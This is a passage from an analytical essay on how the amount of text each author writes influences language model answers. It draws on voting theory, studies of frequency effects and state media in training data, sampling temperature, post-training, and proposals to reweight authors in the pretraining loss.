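*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo 2 models on facts that can be stated in either direction, such as who is married to whom. The models recognised more of these facts when the name mentioned more often in the training corpus came first. One model confirmed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but did not confirm that Raul has a sibling named Diego. When both names appeared more than 100,000 times in the corpus, the order made no significant difference.

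Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, also found that frequency stopped mattering in some cases. They gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models gave the memorised answer more often for countries whose names are mentioned frequently. The effect was absent in the two largest Qwen3 models, whose developers report training them on 36 trillion tokens. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have seen enough text about even the least-mentioned countries, or that the general word-frequency list may have been a poor substitute for the training corpus, which was unavailable.

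In these tests, nearly all the text gives the same answer. Doubling the number of documents that name Warsaw as Poland's capital leaves Warsaw's share of the answers close to 100%, so the extra text can only help the model learn the fact. On a disputed question, extra text from one side keeps changing that side's share. That the effect of extra text levels off for facts therefore doesn't imply that a prolific campaigner's influence levels off too.

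### Training on contradictory answers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, controls the share of each answer directly. Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems, gave each a correct and an incorrect solution, and trained models from scratch on both. In one version of the corpus, the incorrect solutions contained random errors. In the other, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, which Krestnikov calls a coherent error.

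Researchers usually score such a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution more probability than one incorrect solution. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose half the text gives the correct answer to a problem and the other half is split equally among ten wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer 50% probability and each wrong answer 5%, so the correct answer gets more probability in every comparison even though the model has no tendency towards the truth. Elections have the same problem, known as vote splitting, when similar candidates divide their supporters.

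Krestnikov instead adds the probability of the correct solution to the probabilities of all the wrong solutions the error-generating program could have produced, and reports the correct solution's share of the total. If correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, a model that reproduces those frequencies scores exactly 50%.

Models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% when trained on random errors. In the formula above, this makes $b$ about 1.4, so one correct solution had as much influence as 1.4 incorrect ones. Against coherent errors, the correct solution got 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings tend to get more probability. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same contrast, giving the correct solution 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and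 49.3% to 50.7% against coherent ones.

In models with fewer than 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against random errors was under 50%, partly because very small models spread probability over wrong answers that never occurred in the text. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a corpus with no false rule, the correct answer's share on a similar measure was only 64%, although the true value was 100%.

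Two further results complicate the contrast between random and coherent errors. When a false rule affected only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution had the larger share, at 55.6% with 86 million parameters. In another test, the wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, which gave the model a pattern to learn. The correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. Krestnikov notes that this could reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false answers.

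Krestnikov also varied how often the errors appeared. The table below gives results for the 86-million-parameter models when there were one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. The last two columns include only problems whose solutions were all the same length, which removes the advantage of shorter strings.

| Correct to incorrect solutions | Correct share of the text | Correct share of the probability, all problems | Correct share of the probability, equal lengths | Incorrect solutions needed to match one correct one, equal lengths |
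|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 1.3 |
| 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 1.4 |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 1.8 |

The amount of text matters, but less than proportionally. If the model weighted solutions in proportion to their amount of text, the odds of the correct solution would fall by a factor of 4 between the first and last rows. They fell by a factor of 2.9 on problems of equal length and 2.3 on all problems, which gives $\gamma$ values of about 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. Each figure comes from only two training runs, and Krestnikov cautiously interprets them as evidence that the advantage of correct solutions does not shrink as errors multiply. One possible reason is that random errors have no common pattern for a model to learn, so adding more of them does little to make any particular wrong answer more likely.

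For coherent errors, Krestnikov varied the ratio only in the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters. The false solution beat the correct one in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the text was false, 85% when 70% was false, and 90% when 80% was false. Volume therefore mostly determines which solution the model gives the higher probability, but these percentages don't measure how much higher it is. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 60% on every problem in the first case, so the false solution would win every comparison.

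Political disputes are probably more like coherent errors than random ones, because the people on each side tend to give the same answer. For such disputes, Krestnikov's results suggest that neither side has an advantage when both write the same amount. But a test with equal amounts measures only $b$, because the ratio of the amounts is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. If 60% of the text supports one side, that side would get 60% of the probability with $\gamma$ at 1 and 69% with $\gamma$ at 2, and the results for coherent errors are consistent with both.

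Krestnikov also tested real prose by replacing every mention of one place with another in half the training text, such as "Japan" for "France" throughout 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. The models predicted the original version better in 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so the original text had no advantage. A model trained only on text has no direct access to the world, and a false account can be as easy to predict as a true one if it is consistent and equally common.

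Style may give one side an advantage even if truth does not. Krestnikov cites a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues in which models with conflicting knowledge favored text that was more formal and had better surface quality. If this applies to opinions, a position supported by many lawyers and journalists would have a $b$ above 1, in addition to any weight its supporters gain from quality filters.

### Adding text on one side

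Governments that control the press can increase the amount of text that favours them and reduce the amount that criticises them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how this affects language models. A summary, *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, gives some of the figures. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large collection of web text, Waight and colleagues found more than 40 times as many documents that matched state media as documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

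They then put the same questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet in Chinese and English. Bilingual judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the country in question 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries. The lower figure suggests that the Chinese answers weren't simply more positive about everything.

A comparison of 37 countries found a similar pattern. In the languages of countries with the most severe media control, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time, compared with 54% for countries with a free press. *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, describes a later audit of GPT-5.5 in 38 countries, which again found that answers favoured those in power more in countries with less open media.

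The abstract of *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* calls the cross-national result correlational. Languages differ in many other ways, including their writers' opinions and self-censorship. To test for causation, Waight and colleagues ran pretraining experiments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a later study of state media in training data, summarises their finding that further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media makes models more favourable to the Chinese government.

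This is good evidence that added text can move a model's answers toward that text. It is weaker evidence about whether the effect is proportional to the amount of text, because text seen at the end of training may have more influence than the same text mixed into a full corpus. The comparison with Wikipedia also does not give the share of all Chinese political writing that favours the government, which is needed to estimate $\gamma$.

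Censorship can change that share more efficiently than publishing. Suppose ten documents support a government and ten criticise it. Removing eight of the critical documents raises the favourable share from 50% to 83%. A government that left all the critics online would need to publish 40 more favourable documents to reach the same share. The threat of punishment can also affect a model, because it can stop people from writing critical documents in the first place.

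A far smaller campaign has targeted Wikipedia, where volunteers have made 125 edits adding material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and public bodies. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on the edited sections. It became better at predicting text about animal welfare, and its predictions of unrelated Wikipedia text hardly changed. The researchers recommend this kind of editing to advocacy groups, so they have an interest in finding an effect. They also measured the model's predictions rather than what a chatbot says to users.

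In that experiment, the edits made up all of the added training text, whereas in a real corpus they would be a tiny fraction. But their influence depends on their share of the text on a particular question. A paragraph about a supermarket's policy on eggs might be a large part of everything written on that policy but have almost no effect on a model's answer when asked whether animals have rights.

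### When frequency does not explain the answer

Some preferences in trained models do not follow simple counts of text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which twelve models saw pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and judged which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently chose some outlets over others. In a second test, models chose between real articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets about 3,855 events. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted noticeably with the names.

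Khan and colleagues then checked ten pretraining corpora and found that the favoured outlets did not appear more often near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but high ranks.

This rules out the crude claim that a name gains trust every time it appears beside the right words. It is weaker evidence against token weighting, because a document that accuses an outlet of having no journalistic standards adds as much to the count as one that praises it. A fairer test would count favourable and unfavourable statements separately. The count also does not measure how much text each outlet wrote. An outlet may have written a large share of the corpus and still have a poor reputation in the rest.

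The experiment suggests that authors can have influence that doesn't depend on how much they write. When a model searches the web and chooses which articles to pass on, an outlet's name can affect the choice, so the outlet benefits from what other people have written about it. A small journal with an excellent reputation could have more influence at this stage than a blog with ten times as much text.

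Krestnikov cites research that found that the number of documents needed to plant a behaviour in a model can stay nearly constant as the corpus grows. An author's share of the corpus can therefore be a poor measure of their influence.

### Separating authors from tokens

The evidence for proportionality is strongest where two consistent answers compete in similar contexts, but researchers have mainly measured which answer the model favors there, not by how much. Proportionality fails in Krestnikov's tests with scattered errors, where the correct answer kept more probability than its share of the text. It is also of little use for facts that nobody disputes. In all these experiments, researchers counted documents, mentions or solutions, and none varied the number of authors while keeping the amount of text fixed.

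An experiment could separate the amount of text from the number of authors by using 1,000 statements of equal length about a made-up dispute, 500 for each side. In one corpus, 500 people would write one statement each for side A, while five people would write 100 each for side B. In a second corpus, both sides would have 500 authors. Token weighting predicts that the model will give side A a probability of 50% in both cases. Equal author weighting predicts 99% in the first corpus and 50% in the second.

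The loss has no variable for the author, so a result near 99% would be very surprising, but a smaller shift towards side A is quite possible. Five people have only five styles, and a model could learn to associate side B's answer with those styles. If a stranger then asked the question in different words, the model might rely more on the 500 statements for side A, because many people wrote them in varied ways and more of them would resemble the new context.

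To test this explanation, researchers could rewrite all 1,000 statements in one style. If the shift disappeared, the variety of the writing would have caused it. They could also repeat the experiment with two or nine times as much text on one side to get the missing estimate of $\gamma$ for coherent opinions. Public forums would be a convenient source of more realistic text, because account names would let researchers change the number of writers without changing the total number of words.

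## From the pooled distribution to a single answer

A model that has learned the pooled distribution exactly still has to produce one answer when a user asks a question. One setting determines whether the town's model outputs "yes" nine times in ten or every time, even when the training text and each person's weight stay the same.

### Drawing an author at random

At a setting called temperature 1, the model samples from its fitted probabilities unchanged. This is the random dictatorship that Lee and colleagues object to. An author is chosen at random, with probability proportional to their weight on the question, and that author answers.

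Models write one token at a time, so it might seem that a different author could supply each word. In the ideal case this doesn't happen, because the weights change as the answer grows. Suppose Ana always writes "yes, of course" and Ben always writes "no, never". Once the model has produced "no", only Ben's text matches the context and his weight is 1. For any two tokens $y_1$ and $y_2$ after context $x$,

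$$\bar p(y_1 \mid x)\,\bar p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, p_i(y_1 \mid x)\, p_i(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$$

The right-hand side describes drawing one author at the start and having that author write both tokens. The same holds for longer answers. A real model shares statistics between contexts, though, so it can blend authors within an answer.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, asked which rules of this kind give voters no reason to lie. His voters rank a fixed list of alternatives without ties, and the rule turns their rankings into probabilities. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. Drawing a ballot from a hat is strategy-proof, and so is drawing two alternatives from a hat and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules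 that each either depend on only one voter's ranking or restrict the outcome to two fixed alternatives. With at least three alternatives, a strategy-proof rule that never selects an alternative everybody ranks below some other must be a random mixture of dictatorships. Voters' chances of being dictator need not be equal, so the theorem covers a draw weighted by how much each author writes.

Part of this carries over to training text. Suppose the town has a third option, closing the centre at weekends. At temperature 1, each comment in which Ana backs the weekend plan moves probability away from her real favourite, so she has no reason to misstate her view, whichever option is ahead. But Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters' weights are fixed, and Ana can increase hers by writing a tenth comment. Authors also rarely rank the options, and a model that generalises may let text about one option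 affect the probability of another. On a yes-or-no question, majority vote is strategy-proof too, so the theorem gives random ballots no special status there.

Gibbard called these rules "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions, and another of his results helps explain why. Suppose Ana values full closure at 1, weekend closure at 0.95 and no closure at 0, while Ben values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. The weighted draw has an expected value of 0.9 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben. Both would rather have weekend closure for certain, but the draw never selects it because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard showed that, with three or more alternatives, the only strategy-proof rule that always avoids such losses is an outright dictatorship.

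His community, however, makes one decision that binds everyone, while a model draws a new answer for each user. Over a thousand conversations, Ben's answer appears about a hundred times, although any one user may never see it.

Some evidence suggests that models behave as if they drew from several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items, and the choices often formed cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Noise around a single ranking could not explain cycles this large, and a mixture of several consistent rankings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single one.

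Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it comes partly from the millions of authors in the pretraining text. But they did not trace any ranking to that text, and they found the same pattern on questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver rather than a disagreement between authors.

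### Temperature changes the voting rule

Temperature, written $T$, reshapes the probabilities before the model samples:

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds between two answers to the power $1/T$. This has the same effect as the exponent $\gamma$ in the test of proportionality, so anyone measuring $\gamma$ from a model's sampled answers has to keep the temperature at 1. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, and the random dictatorship becomes plurality voting. As $T$ grows, the answers become equally likely regardless of the ballots.

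In the invented community, 58.7% of people hold view A, but 47% of authors do, and those authors wrote 23% of the text. The table shows how often A would appear under each weighting.

| Temperature | Weighted by tokens | Equal weight per author | Equal weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 48% | 54% |
| 1 | 23% | 47% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 44% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 1% | 38% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

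No temperature lifts A above 50% under token weighting, so changing the temperature cannot correct for who wrote the text. Low temperatures also hide differences between weightings. At temperature 0, the output is the same whether A has 23% of the weight or 47%.

Plurality voting is prone to vote splitting, and so is a model at low temperature. Suppose 40% of the pool answers the traffic question with "yes", 30% with "no" and 30% with "never". At temperature 1, the model gives one of the two answers against closure 60% of the time. At 0.5, the share of "yes" rises from 40% to 47%, and at 0 the model always answers "yes".

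At temperature 0, writing honestly is also no longer always the best strategy. Suppose 45% of the text favours full closure, 40% no closure and 15% weekend closure. The weekend group gains nothing by writing what it thinks. If its members prefer no closure to full closure, they can make no closure the permanent answer by writing in its favour. Barbera (1977) proved more generally, in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, that a rule that leaves little to chance and respects unanimous preferences is either manipulable or dictatorial.

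### Why the most common answer can beat every author

The case for low temperature is that it can remove mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, whose equal-weight average of experts is a special case of the pool, first proved that sampling at temperature 1 cannot do this in their setting. A model that samples from the average of its experts earns the average of their scores, and an average never exceeds the highest score in it. To outperform the best expert, the model has to favour the most probable answer, which they interpret as a majority vote. (Their formula for temperature differs from the usual one at intermediate settings, but both select the most probable answer in the limit.)

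The vote averages the players' probabilities for each move rather than counting their favourite moves. Suppose one player makes the right move 45% of the time and blunders to the left 55% of the time, while another makes the right move equally often and otherwise blunders to the right. Both players favour a blunder, but the average gives the right move 45% and each blunder 27.5%, so at temperature 0 the model always plays the right move.

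To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess site Lichess. The first model's training data included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. Each game was a string of moves in text, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The 1500 model did not surpass the players in its training data.

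Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious error, and different players make different errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In common positions, moves were indeed less varied in the games with a 1500 limit than in those with lower limits. This explanation is plausible, but it has not been well tested because there were only three limits to compare.

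An earlier chess study fits the same account. Each Maia model in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) was trained on players from one rating band, but usually best predicted the moves of players one band higher. This would be expected if pooling many players removes some of their individual errors, although the result concerns prediction rather than playing strength.

The theory gives every player equal weight, but a file of games weights players by how many games they played. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) includes players with 40,000 recorded games, each of whom would count as much as 400 people with 100 games each. Giving a few players so much weight can eliminate the benefit of voting. If three players independently choose the better of two moves 60% of the time, an equal vote is right 64.8% of the time. If one of them has more than half the weight,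 that player decides every vote, which is then right 60% of the time.

Later work drops the assumption that everyone faces the same positions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, let each expert's weight depend on the context, as $w_i(x)$ does. A model can then beat all its sources even at temperature 1, provided that experts write more about what they know. For two experts, $a$ and $b$, their condition is

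$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(w_a(x) - w_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is the expert's expected score in context $x$. The extra weight has to go, on average, to the better expert. This is the best argument for token weighting on matters of fact, since a lawyer probably does write more about law than other people do.

Unequal volume weakens the effect. A lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% on the other's, an average of 70%. If each devotes 80% of their writing to their own subject and they write equal amounts, the pool is right 82% of the time. If the cryptographer writes nine times as much in total, the figure drops to 76%, because the cryptographer then writes most of the text even on law.

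Abreu and colleagues tested their ideas with GPT-2 and simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only around 20% at temperature 1. When the experts were specialists, the model's accuracy rose as they kept more closely to what they knew. In most of the experiments every expert wrote the same amount, so those experiments do not show what happens when the most prolific expert is also the least reliable.

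In a further experiment, a larger model correctly answered 34% of questions that combined two facts, where no single expert knew both, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Drawing an author cannot explain this result, because no author in the training text could have given those answers.

All these tests have correct answers, so an unusual reply is often a mistake. When the question is whether to close a town centre, Ben's "no" is a disagreement with Ana's "yes" rather than a mistake, but low temperature removes it just the same.

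### When the prompt names a speaker

Prompts pose the most serious difficulty for the comparison with voting. A user can ask a model how a shift worker or a Quaker would answer, whereas a losing party cannot win an election by having the question reworded. Evidence about a speaker shifts weight to authors who write like that speaker, just as Ben's signature gave him all the weight.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose the words "as a shift worker" come before statements of view A ten times as often as before statements of view B. The odds of A in the invented community go from 23:77 to 230:77, so A's probability rises from 23% to 75%. At temperature 0, adding those words would take A from never appearing to appearing every time. On this account, a model can give a minority view to anyone whose prompt asks for it.

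The objection is right that a prompt can bring out the views of a group with a low weight, but the lower the weight, the stronger the cue the user has to supply. If a group wrote 10% of the text on a question, its members must be nine times as likely as other authors to write the prompt before the group's views get half the probability. If it wrote 0.1%, they must be 999 times as likely. People who wrote nothing have a weight of zero, which no prompt can raise, although a model may guess their views from what others wrote about them.

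Most users also don't specify whose view they want. Someone who asks whether the centre should close has not asked for the view of Ana, Ben or a shift worker, so the model must answer from some default mixture of perspectives. They may not know which perspectives are missing, and so cannot ask for them.

Even a precise request works less well for a group with little text. In Kapatsinski's experiment, a transformer relied more on neighbouring contexts when a context was rare, so an imitation of such a group will include more of how other people write. Outsiders may also have written much of the text that mentions the group. Chawla and colleagues cite research in which models standing in for survey respondents misrepresented identity groups or made them seem more uniform than they are.

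Chess gives a rough measure of how much an individual's own record helps prediction. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, general models for players of a similar rating predicted 53.5% of the moves of people with 10,000 recorded games and 54.4% for people with 40,000. Further training on each player's own games raised these figures to 57.8% and 59.3%. The improvement was only about half a point larger for the players with four times as many games. But even 10,000 games is an extremely large record, so these results are weak evidence about how much a record of ten games would help.

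### What post-training selects

Post-training changes the probabilities themselves, so its effects remain whatever temperature the user chooses. Wagner and Abend explain the change with a biased coin. A model that estimates a distribution should say "heads" as often as heads occurs, while a model that tries to be right should say "heads" every time. Pretraining has the first aim, and training on a reward has the second, because the reward is highest when the best-scoring response has all the probability. Developers normally add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model. With the usual form of penalty, the ideal result is

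$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

If "yes" and "no" earn the same reward, their odds stay at nine to one. Suppose that 1% of the old model's answers set out both sides, and that raters score these $7\beta$ higher. Their share rises to 92%. The assistant now usually sets out both sides, although almost nobody in the corpus did, and in the remaining 8% of answers "yes" still leads by nine to one. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches 1, however few people wrote it.

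Evidence that finished models are narrower than people is mixed. Chawla and colleagues fitted the same mixture of rankings to human choices in the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The main human ranking, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives, and a third had 15%. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking, which correlated with the main human one at 0.68. Setting the temperature to 0 would do roughly the same to the human distribution, leaving only the main ranking.

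The other models' answers did not reduce to a single ranking. Converting the mixture weights into an effective number of rankings gives 2.6 for people, 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and between 1.9 and 4.9 for the other six models, four of which scored higher than people. Gemma 4 31B had 3.1 when it judged which jokes were funnier. Some of this variety may be confusion, as with Denver, so a high number does not establish that a model represents many human views. Chawla and colleagues compared the models with people rather than with the corresponding base models, so they could not isolate the effect of post-training.

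A 2026 study followed Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model through its training stages. The researchers used 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, and had a language model judge which value each response favoured. They used these judgements to rank 265 values after each stage. The ranking changed most during instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It changed least during the final stage, reinforcement learning, perhaps because the rewards depended only on answers that a program could check.

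Instruction tuning moved the model towards values associated with caution and with refusing harmful requests, and preference optimisation then partly reversed this shift. This is evidence that post-training selects among values, but not that it narrows the range of answers, because a ranking of values does not measure how varied the answers are.

The researchers also continued training the instruction-tuned model on real chatbot conversations. Training on only the more cautious half of the conversations made the model more cautious than training on all of them, so the balance of the examples mattered more than their number.

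## Giving every author an equal vote

Temperature and post-training change how a model uses the pool of authors, but not how much each author counts in it. A developer who objected to weighting authors by token count would have to change the pretraining loss, most simply by weighting every author equally.

### Why authors might count equally

Ana and Ben will both have to live with the decision about their town centre. If people ask a widely used model what the town should do, Ana's eight extra comments don't seem to give her a stronger claim than Ben's to influence the answer. This is the usual argument for equal votes. It requires only that voters' interests matter equally, not that voters are equally wise, so it applies to questions about how people should live together but not to factual questions such as the boiling point of water.

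Another argument applies to facts as well. One person's repetitions are not independent evidence, and statisticians have a formula for how much they are worth. If the errors in any two statements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ statements carry as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If Ana simply repeats herself, $\rho$ is 1 and her nine comments count as one. In the invented community, each prolific writer states a view 81 times and each occasional writer once. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces the 81 statements to the equivalent of 9, and no number of further statements could take the total past 10. The formula therefore supports giving heavy writers much less than their share of the text, but it reaches exact equality only if people add nothing by repeating themselves.

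Human readers also discount repetition too little. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed 177 students comments on a fictitious plan to preserve open space in New Jersey, supposedly from a focus group of five homeowners. Some students read one comment in favour, some read three from the same man, and some read the same three from three different men. The groups' average estimates of support among the state's homeowners were 57%, 66% and 72%, respectively. One man's repetition had about 60% of the effect of three separate people, and the pattern held among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken. Weaver and colleagues expected repetition to matter most when people had little else to go on, as these students did. Token weighting does not discount repetition at all, since three statements count the same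 whether one person or three people wrote them.

Giving every author an equal vote is also a problem when authors copy one another. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest dividing voters into blocs with correlated judgements and weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. If forty residents paste the same campaign's paragraph, their equal claim to be heard is a reason to count all forty, but they may have supplied only one independent judgement, which is a reason to count them once.

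### Why volume might deserve weight

Writing takes effort, and people tend to write about matters that affect them. A wheelchair user who writes twenty posts about the town's kerbs may have more at stake than a neighbour who comments once, and giving each author one vote ignores that difference. But how much people write also depends on their spare time, so a nurse on night shifts may care just as much about the kerbs and post nothing.

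Heavy writers also cover subjects that nobody else does. Suppose a programmer spends twenty years documenting an obscure piece of software. Under equal author weighting, the programmer still has all the weight on questions about that software, because nobody else has written about it. But all of that documentation counts for no more in the loss than one comment on a football match by someone who wrote nothing else, and a model with limited capacity is less accurate in contexts that contribute little to the loss. Equal weighting could therefore leave the model knowing less, even on subjects where nobody disagrees.

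Expertise is a weaker argument for weighting authors by volume than it first appears. Abreu and colleagues found a benefit when experts write more about what they know, but that benefit depends on how authors divide their writing among subjects, and weighting authors equally doesn't change that division. In the example of the lawyer and the much more prolific cryptographer, equal weighting would raise the pool's accuracy from 76% back to 82%.

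The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for unequal votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He held that everyone should have a voice but not an equal one, because the judgement of a wiser or better person is worth more. He would have given extra votes to graduates, professionals and people who had done skilled or managerial work for some years, and to anyone, however poor, who passed a voluntary examination. Many interpreters treat this as a temporary step towards equal votes, but Mill called equal voting "in principle wrong", and *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes their reading.

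Token weighting would not have satisfied Mill, though. He rejected property as a basis for extra votes, except as a stopgap, because getting rich depends more on accident than on merit. Volume of writing has a similar defect, since it depends on leisure, temperament and an internet connection. He also insisted that the people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else combined, but in the invented community, ten writers have 90% of the weight. And he thought people had a right to feel insulted at "being made a nobody", whereas token weighting gives no vote to people who write nothing.

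Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, notes that Mill would also have denied the vote to people who could not read or do arithmetic, paid no tax or could not support themselves. Quality filters resemble his scheme more than weighting by volume does, because they are at least meant to assess the writing. But the rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored school newspapers from richer places higher, and an author with a low score cannot take an examination to raise it.

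In *Considerations*, Mill left open how many extra votes knowledge should earn. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights for a special case in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Their voters share a goal, judge independently and choose between two options, one of which is correct. If the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand and voter $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, the group is right most often when it takes a weighted majority vote with

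$$w_i \propto \log\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

Shapley and Grofman give an example with five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. The group is right 87.7% of the time with equal votes, which is less often than either of the best two alone, but 92.7% of the time with the optimal weights. Under those weights, the best two decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

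People have to be much more competent than others to justify a large difference in weight. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. In the invented community, a prolific writer has 81 times the weight of an occasional one. If occasional writers are right 60% of the time, prolific writers would deserve that ratio only if they were wrong about once in 180 trillion questions. Even a ratio of 9 to 1 would require them to be right 97.5% of the time. The 81-to-1 ratio becomes plausible only if occasional writers do barely better than chance. If they were right 51% of the time, prolific writers would need to be right 96% of the time.

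Developers don't know these probabilities, and volume is a poor guide to them. Among Amazon's film reviewers, quality did not correlate strongly with quantity. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) finds that the standard frequentist approach to statistics offers no optimal rule when a group has to estimate its members' competence from data. When nobody can measure competence, equal votes are a reasonable fallback, and Shapley and Grofman expect a simple majority to be close to optimal in many large groups. However, *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that majority rule in a very large group can be almost sure to choose the wrong option, for example if each member is right slightly less than half the time.

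Some organisations already weight votes by quantity. Decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely on computer code, usually give members one vote for each digital token they own. (These tokens are tradable assets, not units of text.) In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) cites a sample of 21 such organisations, in 17 of which fewer than ten holders or delegates controlled a majority. Partial abstention, in which large holders cast only some of their votes, is one of the methods that do best in his analysis. He assumes that these holders know how reliable they are and want the group to be right. Prolific authors can't withhold part of the weight of text they have already published, but a developer could reduce it.

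### Evidence or votes

A more radical defence of weighting by volume is that a corpus is nothing like an election: it is evidence about language, the world and what people write, and a model should learn as much from it as possible. If Ana wrote nine of the town's ten comments, she will probably write the next one too, so 0.9 is the right probability for her answer. Moving the model to 0.5 would raise its average loss on the existing answers from 0.33 to 0.69. On this view, Ben has no grievance, because he was never entitled to an equal share of the prediction.

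That is a good defence of token weighting for a base model that predicts text, but people also ask models questions of value, such as whether the centre should close. Predicting who will comment next doesn't answer that question. Strnad points out that when no answer is correct, a vote at least partly combines preferences rather than information. Optimal weights depend on how often each voter is correct, so they can't justify giving Ana more influence on such a question.

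Shapley and Grofman suggest a definition that would cover such cases, where the correct option is the one that a majority of an infinitely large voting population would choose. An author's competence would then be their chance of agreeing with that majority, and writing a lot gives no reason to expect agreement. In the invented community, 58.7% of people hold view A, but only half of the occasional writers and two of the ten prolific ones do. If the same pattern held on every question, the formula would give occasional writers a weight of zero and prolific writers a negative weight, so the best guess at the majority's view would be the opposite of what most prolific writers said.

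### Reweighting the loss

To change authors' weights, a developer can multiply each token's term in the loss by a factor $m_i$ that depends on its author. The weights in the ideal pool become

$$w_i(x) = \frac{m_i\, n_i\, q_i(x)}{\sum_j m_j\, n_j\, q_j(x)}$$

Setting $m_i = 1$ gives token weighting, and $m_i = 1/n_i$ gives equal author weighting. A power rule with $m_i = n_i^{a-1}$ falls between them when $a$ is between 0 and 1, because an author's total weight is $n_i^a$. Developers already use the same formula to increase the share of smaller languages. Under a cap with $m_i = \min(1, c/n_i)$, an author's total weight grows with the number of tokens up to $c$ and then stays constant.

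| Rule | Factor on each token | View A's share | Prolific writers' share of the weight | Effective number of authors | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
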